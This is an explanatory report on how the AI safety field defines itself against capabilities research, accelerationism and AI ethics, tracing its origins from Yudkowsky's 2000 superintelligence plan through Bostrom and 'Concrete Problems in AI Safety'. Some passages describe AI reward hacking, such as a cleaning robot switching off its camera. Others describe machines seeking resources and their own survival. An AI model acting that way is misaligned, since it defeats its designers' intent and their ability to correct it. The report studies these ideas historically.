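# How the AI safety field defines itself against rival research programmes, and the assumptions it inherits

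## The groups, their names and the sociological concepts

AI safety is a field of research and policy work that aims to reduce harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), above all catastrophic harm. Its researchers study how to make AI systems act as people intend, test new systems for dangerous abilities and advise governments. The field grew out of a few small organisations in the 2000s. It now has its own funders, web forums and career programmes, along with government institutes in Britain and the United States and teams inside the largest AI companies.

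People in the field often explain their work by contrasting it with other work, usually capabilities research, which mainly makes AI systems able to do more. They also contrast it with the movement to speed up AI and with the study of AI's present social harms. But the Singularity Institute, one of the field's first organisations, was founded in 2000 to build a machine far more intelligent than any person, and many safety researchers today work for the companies that build the most capable systems. This has led to a long-running dispute over whether AI safety is a separate research programme or a branch of the capabilities research it opposes.

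### Four groups

The AI safety field consists of the researchers, funders and organisations who describe their own work as reducing harm from advanced AI. This report relies on self-description because the field has no agreed definition. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) examines the simplest candidate, that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. That definition would include a study of racial bias in hiring software, but people in the field mostly do not use the term so broadly. They talk about catastrophe, and especially about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A typical claim, from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), is that increasingly capable AI could conceivably lead to human extinction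 without ever reaching human-level intelligence.

Capabilities-first laboratories prioritise making AI more capable over everything else. Many aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most intellectual work. They typically claim that safety follows from capability, or that engineers can add it as they build and deploy systems. In *Casting new light on the war between AI ‘doomers’ and ‘boomers’*, Gina Helfrich of the University of Edinburgh describes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as pushing the industry to release tools, including ChatGPT, that others might have thought unready.

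Accelerationists hold that AI development should go as fast as possible. In 2022, an online movement took the name effective accelerationism, or e/acc. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* quotes a typical claim by the investor Reid Hoffman, that the answer to our challenges is "not to slow down technology but to accelerate it".

AI ethics is the research community that works on bias, accountability, labour and other present harms of AI. Helfrich belongs to this community and makes its typical argument. She argues that regulators should attend to harms that are already happening, such as the psychological damage to gig workers who clean up the output of AI models, and that existential risk is largely "a bugbear and a distraction".

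People and organisations often belong to more than one of these groups. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, some directors had ties to the movement that funds much safety research, so both camps were present in one company. Schneier on Security remarks that many researchers who warn of extinction are building AI at full speed. Anthropic, which sells some of the most capable models, listed "existential risk to humanity" among the risk factors in its share prospectus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

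Fewer people work across safety and ethics. Roytburg (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that over 80% of collaborations stay within one field or the other. The subjects they study are less separate than the people. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), an analysis of 3,555 papers, found both communities working on transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

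### The names of the field

In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn coined the term "boundary work" for the ways researchers distinguish their work from other people's to gain authority, money or autonomy. One of his examples was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall. Tyndall described science as empirical and useful when he argued against the clergy, but as pure inquiry for its own sake when his rivals were engineers, who had a better claim to usefulness. Neither description was false, but he chose the one that suited his opponent. The AI safety field's successive names can be analysed in the same way.

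The earliest name was "Friendly AI". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, coined it for superintelligent machines that reliably act on human values, and the name suited people who meant to build such machines. The institute's mission later moved from creating friendly AI to reducing the risk of unfriendly AI, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. The institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), still used "Friendly AI" in drafts of its research agenda on 23 October 2014 but had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November, as Rob Bensinger of MIRI reports in the forum discussion *When was the term AI alignment coined*.

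Bensinger recalls that the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested the word "alignment". Another participant asked Russell, who said he had not coined it. Both may be right, since *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* traces the term to "the value alignment problem" in a November 2014 essay by Russell, but also finds "value alignment" in a little-cited 2002 conference paper. Bensinger says MIRI dropped "value" so that people would not think teaching a machine human values was the whole problem.

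"AI safety" came into use around 2015. In the blog post *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a former research director of the British government's AI Safety Institute interprets the term as an attempt to make work on existential risk respectable by broadening the subject to include problems such as self-driving car crashes. The post's example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that uses a cleaning robot to explain its research problems. This is one participant's interpretation of other people's motives, written years later. Critch and Krueger give a more mundane explanation for the use of smaller problems. They say that most work relevant to extinction also applies to smaller problems, which authors use to be concrete. The broad name also came to cover people with no particular interest in extinction. Yarin Gal, who was a research director at the institute at the same time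 as the blogger, was happy to say that he worked on AI safety but did not describe his work as "existential safety".

According to the same post, people concerned with extinction popularised that longer term to counter the dilution that had seemed useful a few years before. In 2020, Critch and Krueger distinguished existential safety from safety more generally. They wrote that the AI systems of that year were too limited to threaten humanity's existence. Making those systems safer could help with existential safety if the solutions carried over to stronger systems, but a technique that did not carry over might do harm by creating false confidence. Fairness, accountability and transparency mostly fell outside "safety", though Critch and Krueger thought such problems could become existential once AI had much more influence on the world. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*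 (Burden et al., 2023) defines existential safety as preventing AI from posing risks comparable in moral weight to human extinction, or worse.

Meanwhile "alignment", once the narrow term, was becoming a broad one. The sequel post, *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, dates the change to GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that preceded ChatGPT. GPT-3 could translate a word, but the user had to present the request as a list for it to continue. Alignment techniques turned such models into products that follow plain instructions, and AI researchers began to call this work "alignment". The post mentions a researcher who claimed to "just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and adds that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite.

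Governments changed the names again in 2025. On 14 February the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, includes weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse in the institute's remit and excludes a focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Kyle insisted that the work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus had been on security from the start. Ten days later a minister told Parliament that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The renamed institute therefore kept the safety field's most typical worry, that models themselves could be dangerous, but dropped the focus on bias, a central subject of AI ethics. Michael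 Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was among the critics in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

The American renaming went further in its stated purpose. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and said the centre would both evaluate and enhance American innovation. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) interpreted the new name as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness.

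The daily work changed less than that suggests. CAISI kept testing frontier models and had a head of AI safety, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, though in June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. In late September President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". By November CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name used in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* points out that, for now, the order's term covers exactly what federal law already counted as AI. The American government therefore calls all AI by the name the field had reserved for the kind it feared most.

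Gieryn's concept explains a pattern in these changes. The 2015 name could win over computer scientists who found talk of extinction embarrassing, while "existential safety" excluded some of the people the broader name had included. "Security" was a response to politicians who, according to the first blog post, had come to hear "safety" as code for left-wing causes. The concept does not show that anyone chose a name cynically, since a name can be both useful and accurate, as Tyndall's descriptions were.

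### Concepts for studying a research community

While boundary work happens at the edge of a field, the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina studied what happens inside. Her book *Epistemic Cultures* (1999) introduced the term "epistemic culture" for the shared practices by which a community produces what it counts as knowledge. She compared particle physicists, who share one enormous detector and spend much of their effort understanding its errors, with molecular biologists, who work in small laboratories and tend to respond to a failed experiment by varying the procedure and trying again.

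Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, draw a comparable contrast between AI safety and fair machine learning, the technical side of AI ethics. If software advises judges on whom to hold before trial, a fairness researcher translates a norm that institutions already recognise into a formula, such as equal error rates for black and white defendants, and checks the software against it. A safety researcher of the kind they describe treats what people want as unknown and asks whether the system could learn it from their behaviour. Each might accept the facts in the other's result and still consider it irrelevant.

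The similar-sounding term epistemic community comes from political science. Peter Haas (1992) applied it to networks of experts whom governments consult when uncertain and who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy goal. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* calls the safety field such a community, on a looser definition that requires only clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge. The paper finds these in web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and it traces many of the values to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The field fits Haas's stricter definition less well because its members can have very different policy goals. For example, a safety researcher at an AI company may share a fear and most of their reading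 with a campaigner who wants that company to stop, but disagree with the campaigner about policy.

In 1970 the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos described a research programme as a hard core of assumptions that its members do not question, surrounded by a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they revise when observations contradict them. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's laws and posited another planet, which they then found. In AI safety, a plausible hard core is the belief that sufficiently capable AI could escape human control with catastrophic results, and that early research can make this less likely. Beliefs about when this might happen, and with what kind of machine, would belong to the belt. For example, MIRI's 2014 agenda concerned superintelligence, but by 2020 Critch and Krueger held that the danger did not require even human-level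 AI.

Lakatos called a programme progressive if such revisions yield new predictions that come true, and degenerating if they only explain away failures. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* in effect claims progress by arguing that GPT-3 showed that getting a model to do what people want is a separate problem from making it capable of doing it, and that researchers who had dismissed the problem came to work on it. A sceptic could answer that a model which needs careful prompting is very different from a machine with aims of its own, and that the field kept the word "alignment" while the problem it referred to changed.

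David Bloor's symmetry principle (1976) requires sociologists to explain beliefs regarded as true and beliefs regarded as false by the same kinds of cause. The Schneier on Security essay breaks this rule by linking fear of extinction to a radical philanthropic movement, cryptocurrency money and scientists' investment in their own creations, while attributing the concerns of AI ethics to insight and good documentation. A symmetrical account would also examine which careers and grants sustain AI ethics, and what evidence changed the minds of people who now fear extinction. It would not imply that the two sets of beliefs are equally well founded, because Bloor's rule covers how sociologists explain a belief, not whether the belief is true.

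### A separate programme or a branch?

The groups disagree about which of them are alike. According to *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, people in AI ethics see the safety field as accelerationist, accelerationists see it as part of AI ethics, and the safety field would like to be friends with both. The investor Marc Andreessen's 2023 accelerationist manifesto, which Helfrich quotes, for example, puts "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" on the same list of enemy ideas. Helfrich instead groups the people who hope for AGI with those who dread it, because both believe it is close. Some critics also trace both to one ideological tradition, which they refer to by the acronym TESCREAL.

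In Lakatos's terms, two camps with the same hard core belong to one programme, even if they disagree about everything in the protective belt. Much then depends on whether the belief in imminent AGI belongs to the core or the belt. If safety research would lose its point without that belief, Helfrich's observation damages the claim of independence. Critch and Krueger treat the belief as dispensable. They call the timing of advanced AI unknown and do not say the danger requires AGI.

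"Branch" is also ambiguous in this dispute. It can mean that AI safety descends from the same founders as the programme it opposes, that it rests on the same beliefs, or that its results end up in the same products. Any of these could be true without the others. Chemistry, for example, descends from alchemy, and chemists kept much of the glassware but gave up the beliefs.

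## How AI safety grew out of a plan to build superintelligence quickly

The claim about shared founders is the easiest to check, because the founders argued on public mailing lists whose archives are still online. In the 1990s, much of the discussion about machines smarter than people took place among transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. One of their main forums was the Extropians mailing list. Extropians, the optimists of the movement, expected rapid technological progress, and many distrusted governments that might get in its way.

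They took the word "Singularity" from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He also asked whether anyone could guide events so that humanity survived. In September 1998 he discussed the idea with members of the list, including Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. The exchange, collected in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), opens with the question of whether a human could understand a posthuman at all.

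### The plan

In November 1996, aged seventeen, Yudkowsky advertised a new web page in a mailing-list post, *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996). He gave the page's interim meaning of life as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" On 1 January 2000, in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), he offered the Extropians a strategy for getting there, with a target date of 2010.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed that volunteers write an open-source AI system to help programmers. Companies would adopt it because it made software cheaper, and the resulting industry would pay for improvements. Researchers could then build a "seed AI" able to redesign itself and use each gain in intelligence for the next redesign. Yudkowsky expected the seed AI to pass quickly from well below human intelligence to well above it. It would then invent advanced nanotechnology, probably within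 days, and use it to disable nuclear weapons. A nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, would raise money for the whole plan, eventually mainly from Silicon Valley millionaires.

He also planned for opposition. He said supporters should fight attempts to regulate AI, and evade the regulations if they lost. They should also keep in mind that the project might have to move to Australia or China, or continue underground with anonymous contributors.

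Yudkowsky was in a hurry because of nanotechnology, the construction of machines atom by atom. He thought a war fought with it could sterilise the Earth. He gave nanotechnology even odds of arriving by about 2010 and expected AI around 2020 if nobody made a special effort, so AI had to be sped up by about ten years to arrive first. Because he saw extinction as the alternative, he thought people could not "afford to be picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get". The founding document of the effort to speed up AI was therefore already a plan to prevent human extinction.

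Yudkowsky called his method for choosing between plans "navigation". It scores each action by multiplying the value of every possible future by its probability given that action, then adding up the results. In his example, one action has a 30% chance of leading to nanotechnological war and a 50% chance of leading to a Singularity, while for another action the chances are 20% and 45%. If a Singularity is worth 1, a war −1 and anything else 0, the first action scores 0.20 and the second 0.25, so the second is better although it makes a Singularity less likely. The method does not inherently favour speed. But the example leaves out the possibility of a Singularity that goes badly, and including it with a large negative value can give a more cautious action the higher score.

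### The belief that Yudkowsky gave up

Yudkowsky explained in 2008 why he had not worried about that entry. He wrote the autobiographical posts collected in *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* (Yudkowsky, 2017) at least five years after changing his mind, and he presented them as an illustration of irrational belief, which gave him a reason to make his younger self look wrong in instructive ways. He also warned that he did not trust his reconstruction of the old arguments and found his old writing too painful to reread.

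According to *My Childhood Death Spiral* (Yudkowsky, 2008), Yudkowsky concluded from his own experience that a superintelligence would be supremely moral. He had worked out his ethics by thinking, so it seemed obvious to him that thinking better would make anyone more ethical. When people objected that intelligence has nothing to do with being good, he thought they were refusing to face how much intelligence matters.

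By 1997 he wanted an argument that nobody could escape. As he reconstructs it in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (Yudkowsky, 2008), it went roughly as follows:

1. Either life has a meaning or it does not.
2. If it does not, every outcome has a value of zero. That possibility cannot make one action better than another, so we can ignore it and act as if life has a meaning.
3. Humans have argued about what the meaning is for 2,500 years without settling it, so the problem is probably too hard for us.
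4. We therefore need a superintelligence to solve it.

Someone might object that the superintelligence would wipe out humanity. He answered that this person must believe either that doing so is right, or that nothing is right or wrong, in which case building the machine cannot be wrong either.

The most damaging flaw he later found was his unnoticed assumption that any mind that worked out what it should do would necessarily do it. If that assumption is false, human lives may matter enormously to humans while no logic compels a machine to care about them. A superintelligence could then kill everyone without making any mistake in its reasoning, and it would still be a catastrophe. In *Could Anything Be Right?* he describes the same gap as a programming problem. He had assumed that a superintelligence would inevitably discover morality, but had not asked where it would get the procedure for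 doing so if he could not write that procedure into the first version.

In 2008 Yudkowsky still believed that intelligence was "the lever that lifts worlds", although he no longer expected a superintelligence to break the speed of light. He also still thought his childhood hostility to regulators had been largely right. *Raised in Technophilia* (Yudkowsky, 2008) cites an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents 5,000 casualties a year and causes at least 20,000 to 120,000.

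### Checking the story against the documents

Yudkowsky's later account of the plan's origins mostly agrees with the older documents, though he seems to have toned down the drama. In 2008 he recalled that he knew what he would do with his life as soon as he came across the idea of an intelligence explosion, but denied that it had come as a thunderbolt. Ten years earlier, in the list post *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he had also written that he knew at once, but said that a sentence of Vinge's had "altered" his world.

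He also recalled first noticing the danger of extinction in 1997 or 1998, while arguing about nanotechnology, and taking it as a new reason to do what he already planned. This fits the record, since he was urging maximum speed in 1996 and gave nanotechnology as the reason in 2000.

The change of aim is harder to date. MIRI, as the Singularity Institute is now called, says that it was founded with the goal of "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI" and that it moved most of its research to alignment between 2000 and 2003. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* says that the original mission on the institute's tax forms was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Both accounts can be right if the forms were written slightly after the founding. American nonprofits file them after the year they cover, and the institute received its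 tax-exempt status only in April 2001.

Yudkowsky first retreated from the plan in September 2000, when he marked large parts of it obsolete because he now thought a small private team might manage without a whole industry. This had little to do with safety. By June 2001 he was taking the danger seriously. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote that failure could have arbitrarily large negative consequences and tried to design an AI with benevolent goals. But the contents page still marks regulation and relinquishment (giving the technology up) with a minus sign.

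The institute meanwhile kept working on acceleration, so for about two years it did safety and capabilities research side by side. In July 2001, a month after that document came out, it launched the programming language that Yudkowsky had proposed in his plan, a project it cancelled in 2003. In 2002 he wrote *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a paper on how general intelligence works, for a book on new approaches to building it.

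In his 2008 posts, Yudkowsky does not claim a clean break with his earlier plan. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he says that in 2001 he was finding new justifications for the same old plan. A summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* explains that he first considered Friendly AI as a contingency plan, which let him revise his views on morality gradually, so he began the safety work before he admitted that he needed it. Yudkowsky and Ruby date the final realisation to 2003 in *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*.

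The institute still wanted to build superintelligence. Its mission from 2007 was to develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" AGI, and in 2008 it helped to fund OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI. It later turned to reducing risk, but the mission it adopted in 2013 still included building a superhuman AI with humane goals "as necessary". That October, in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not handling the friendliness of AI on its own and summed up the institute's mission as "just go do it".

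### Sharing a stage with the enthusiasts

From 2006 to 2012 the institute also ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference it launched with Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for predicting that technological progress would accelerate. The first took place at Stanford on 13 May 2006. The investor Peter Thiel had just matched $100,000 of donations to the institute, which fit the plan's fundraising strategy.

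Speakers at the summit talked about whatever advanced technology interested them, and only a few discussed an intelligence explosion, according to *The Singularity Wars*, a history by Joshua Fox, who had followed the institute since 2005. Fox thought the summit had always been "off-topic" for the institute, because Kurzweil and Yudkowsky meant different things by "Singularity". Kurzweil meant the result of ever faster technological change, while Yudkowsky meant the point at which machines begin to improve their own intelligence. Yudkowsky had complained as early as March 2000 that people used the word for the rapid pace of change, in a letter reprinted in *Re: What is the singularity?* (Yudkowsky, 2001).

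In December 2012 Singularity University, which Kurzweil had helped to found, bought the summit. The institute took its present name the following month and announced in April that it would do less outreach and more mathematics. A delighted supporter, commenting on Fox's history, wrote that it had been bizarre to give stage time to people who didn't really agree with the institute. The supporter added that they were now likely to donate more. This is what Gieryn calls boundary work, in which excluding rivals can also help to attract funding.

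### Bostrom's academic version

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher and co-founder of the World Transhumanist Association, brought the concern into universities. He defined existential risk in a 2002 paper and founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Yudkowsky wrote two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković.

Bostrom replaced the story of a personal mistake with a general claim, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. In his best-known example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the Earth into paperclip factories, even though it understands that people would object. He added that machines with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival, because these help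 achieve nearly any goal. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* made these arguments known far beyond the mailing lists.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the paper that introduced the paperclip example, Bostrom argued that superintelligence could protect humanity from nanotechnology and that people should therefore build it as soon as possible, with great care. Yudkowsky had made the same argument in 2000 without the call for care. In his 2014 book, Bostrom put far more weight on learning to control such a machine before anyone built it.

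### Puerto Rico and "Concrete Problems"

Many AI researchers thought worries about superintelligence were science fiction, and a philosopher's book could not make AI safety a subject in their field. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit led by the physicist Max Tegmark, brought some of these researchers together with Bostrom and others who shared his concerns at a private conference in Puerto Rico. The participants included academic computer scientists and people from the leading AI companies.

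The organisers published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". It mentions possible pitfalls and the hope of ending disease and poverty, but not extinction, so a researcher who thought superintelligence was centuries away could sign it. Elon Musk then gave $10 million for research, and the institute chose 37 projects to fund that year. Academics could now get a grant for safety work without joining a transhumanist organisation.

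*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which appeared in June 2016, gave such researchers something to work on. Its lead author was Dario Amodei, then at Google, who had taken part in a 2011 phone call about the Singularity Institute's work between the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky and the donor Jaan Tallinn. Amodei and his co-authors defined accidents as harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that results from poor design. They divided the subject into five problems and used the cleaning robot to illustrate each:

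- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: a robot rewarded for seeing no mess switches off its camera.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers but not a lost phone, and cannot ask a person about every object.
- Safe exploration: it should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in a power socket.
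- Distributional shift: habits it learned in an office could be dangerous in a factory.

Yudkowsky had discussed a similar problem in 2001, in which an AI asked to solve a famous problem in mathematics converts the solar system into computer hardware, killing everyone. In both that scenario and the vase example, a designer specifies one goal and leaves out something that people take for granted, which the machine then destroys. But a graduate student can test a remedy for the vase problem on an existing learning system. Amodei and his colleagues also argued that studying accidents does not require extreme scenarios, and that invoking them could make the discussion needlessly speculative.

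### What the field dropped and what it carried over

By 2016 most of the field had dropped these parts of the original programme:

- The belief that a sufficiently intelligent machine will be good.
- The aim of building superintelligence first, and by a deadline. Most safety researchers now expected other people to build it.
- The design of a seed AI by hand. The new research concerned systems that learn from data.
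- Nanotechnology as the danger that AI must arrive in time to prevent.
- The plan to evade regulators. Distrust of regulation lasted longer, but MIRI now wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved alignment.

It had carried over the following, and whether they are true is a separate question from where they came from:

- The belief that people can build machines far more intelligent than themselves, and that this would be the most important event of the century.
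- The belief that intelligence brings power over the world, and that an AI able to improve itself could gain both quickly.
- The expectation of extreme outcomes, with extinction on one side and an end to poverty and disease on the other.
- The habit of judging actions by how they change the probabilities of different futures, with survival first.
- Concern with the order in which technologies arrive. Yudkowsky's plan recommended speeding up stabilising uses of AI, such as education, and not those that would cause mass unemployment. The later idea of differential progress, advancing safety faster than capability, has the same form.
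- The assumption that if one group refrains from building something dangerous, another will build it. Yudkowsky used this as a rule of planning in 2000, and founders of AI companies later used it to justify building advanced AI themselves.
- Reliance on a few donors who had made their money in technology, among them Thiel, Tallinn and Musk.

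## The field's own account of what sets it apart

By 2016 most safety researchers no longer meant to build superintelligence themselves, but they used the same learning systems as capabilities researchers, went to the same conferences and often had the same employers. They needed a way to tell the two kinds of work apart. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, proposed one, along with an argument that safety needs its own researchers. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.)

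AI safety researchers start by distinguishing intelligence from goodness. A knowledgeable, quick-witted person may still be dishonest or cruel, and they expect the same could be true of machines. More intelligence could help an AI system avoid mistakes, but it could also make the system better at causing harm, or more useful to someone who wants to cause it. This argument doesn't need Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, only the weaker claim that intelligence does not guarantee good behaviour. If that claim is true, capabilities research alone has a mixed effect on safety.

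Proponents of AI safety research also argue that too few people work on it. Researchers tend to neglect a problem if it concerns rare disasters or the far future, if the harm falls on outsiders, or if colleagues do not think it respectable. Catastrophic AI risk has all these features, while capabilities research has no shortage of people. The argument is weaker for safety work that improves products, because companies have their own reasons to fund it.

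Engineers also cannot rely on learning from accidents if a single accident could be an existential catastrophe. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines". A system that works with probability *p* has *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, so 99% reliability is two nines and 99.9% is three. Most products reach a point where they are reliable enough. But if each year carries the same small chance of an existential catastrophe, one more nine divides that chance by ten and makes civilisation last ten times longer on average. Extra reliability therefore stays valuable, though each nine may also be harder to achieve than the last.

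Some AI safety researchers also want safety work to start early. They cite a 1984 report on aircraft for the US Department of Defense, which estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. AI companies replace their models much more often than air forces replace aircraft, so early choices may constrain them less. But the designers of the first internet protocols gave little attention to security, and users still face the resulting problems.

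### Differential progress

The principle behind their test appears earlier in Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which argued that nobody can reliably prevent a technology with large commercial potential, because the world has many independent governments and limited surveillance. An imperfect ban is good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach of a ban on nanobots that replicate themselves in the wild could be fatal.

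People can influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom therefore recommended "differential technological development", or slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. For example, vaccines should come before new biological weapons. Differential progress, the AI safety version of this idea, compares gains in safety and capability with what would have happened anyway.

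The principle does not imply that AI should arrive slowly. Bostrom used it to support his case for building superintelligence before nanotechnology. He reasoned that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually either way, and that developing nanotechnology first would do little to reduce them. Anyone who uses the same principle to argue for slowing AI has to believe that people can use the extra time to make AI safer, and that this matters more than the other risks AI might reduce.

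### A test for safety research

Hendrycks and Mazeika turned differential progress into a test for individual projects. A researcher measures how much a method improves some aspect of safety and how much it improves general capability, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. The project improves the "safety-capabilities balance" if safety rises more than it would have by default. They call any accompanying gain in general capability a capabilities externality.

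Suppose, with invented numbers, that a language model scores 60% on a general exam and handles 40% of dangerous requests correctly, and that in ordinary models each extra point on the exam comes with an extra half point on dangerous requests. Three teams start from this model. One builds a filter that recognises dangerous requests, another trains a bigger model on more data, and the third trains the model on people's ratings of its answers.

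| Project | Exam score | Safety score | Safety expected at that exam score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 60 | 50 | 40 | +10 |
| Bigger model | 80 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Training on ratings | 70 | 55 | 45 | +10 |

The filter and the bigger model both raise safety by ten points, but the bigger model's exam score already predicts its gain, so only the filter counts as safety research. Training on ratings also passes the test, because it improves both scores and beats the default by ten points. It would fail the stricter version that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend to cautious researchers, which allows almost no gain in general capability.

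They also speak loosely of a safety-capabilities ratio, which gives a different ranking. Dividing safety by exam score gives 0.67 for the original model, 0.83 for the filter, 0.79 for training on ratings and 0.63 for the bigger model. By this measure, the bigger model looks harmful instead of neutral, and the filter beats training on ratings.

Neither calculation includes time. Suppose companies would have reached an exam score of 70 a year later without the project. If other safety researchers would have used that year to add 6 points beyond the default, the first model to reach 70 would have had a safety score of 51, so the 55 from training on ratings is an improvement. If they would have added 15 points, the safety score would have been 60, so the project has made the first model at that level less safe. Applying the test properly therefore requires forecasting what everyone else would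 have done.

Real projects can at least come close to meeting the filter. Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted the accuracy of image classifiers against their ability to notice pictures unlike those in their training data. More accurate models were usually better at this, as they are on many other safety measures, but some methods improved it without much change in accuracy. They also discuss adversarial training, in which a model trains on images that an attacker has altered to fool it. The model becomes harder to fool, but it is less accurate on ordinary images and costs more to train. The method easily passes the filter, but they admit that most people who use image classifiers skip it because of the lost accuracy and added cost. Companies may therefore be least willing to adopt the work that most clearly counts as safety research.

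The result of the test also depends on who applies it. One of the examples is their own earlier study, which scored the morality of AI agents in 25 text adventure games. To run it faster, they modified a popular software library to generate text more efficiently, which they acknowledge contributes to capabilities research. They judged the effect minor because other tools already offered similar speedups. That may well be right, but researchers have an interest in reaching that conclusion about their own work.

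### Three norms and the arguments over them

Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to avoid capabilities externalities, the side effects of safety research that make AI systems more capable. They argue that others will improve capabilities anyway, so safety researchers can wait for better systems and then study them. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives two reasons against waiting. The company expected many of the most serious problems to appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. One such method is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge the answer. Hendrycks and Mazeika respond that existing systems already offer plenty of neglected problems. Their advice to wait assumes that companies will let outsiders study the new systems.

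Some researchers object to the norm of avoiding safety research that might speed up capabilities. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), Euan McLean of the research organisation FAR.AI interviewed 17 safety experts. When he asked whether their preferred research might speed up capabilities, they commonly rejected the framing, since any useful safety research might. Ajeya Cotra opposed work that adds "raw horsepower" without improving understanding or control, but supported work that greatly improves understanding even if it accelerates progress. She compared AI developers to drivers in fog, with piles of gold ahead but also spikes and a cliff. She would clear the fog even though the cars would then go faster. This persuaded McLean, who had previously worried about such work. But the argument assumes that developers who see a danger will avoid it, even when there are profits to be made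 close to it and competitors are close behind.

Anthropic said it generally did not publish capabilities research, to avoid speeding up progress. It also trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research. It released Claude only once the gap with publicly available models had narrowed. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so one company's restraint could delay such products only by months.

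MIRI went further and kept much of its safety research private too, fearing that it would help developers or attract investment to AGI. Cotra thought this too secretive. McLean reports the argument that secret work gets little criticism from people with other perspectives, and that secrecy is even a sign of poor results, because people are tempted to share impressive ones. The point about criticism seems right to me only in the weaker sense that outsiders can't correct work they can't read. The inference about quality is doubtful, since researchers who fear misuse have the most reason to hide their best results.

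Some people in the field judge a job by its effect on the race to AGI, because a researcher who joins an AI company may make its models safer while also helping it compete. Five of McLean's interviewees thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad, although concern about safety had played some part in founding all three. Daniel Filan said if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might think something was going wrong. Three interviewees also thought the field was too close to these companies. Employees may want their own company to reach AGI first, and their contracts can restrict what they say about the company, in some cases for life.

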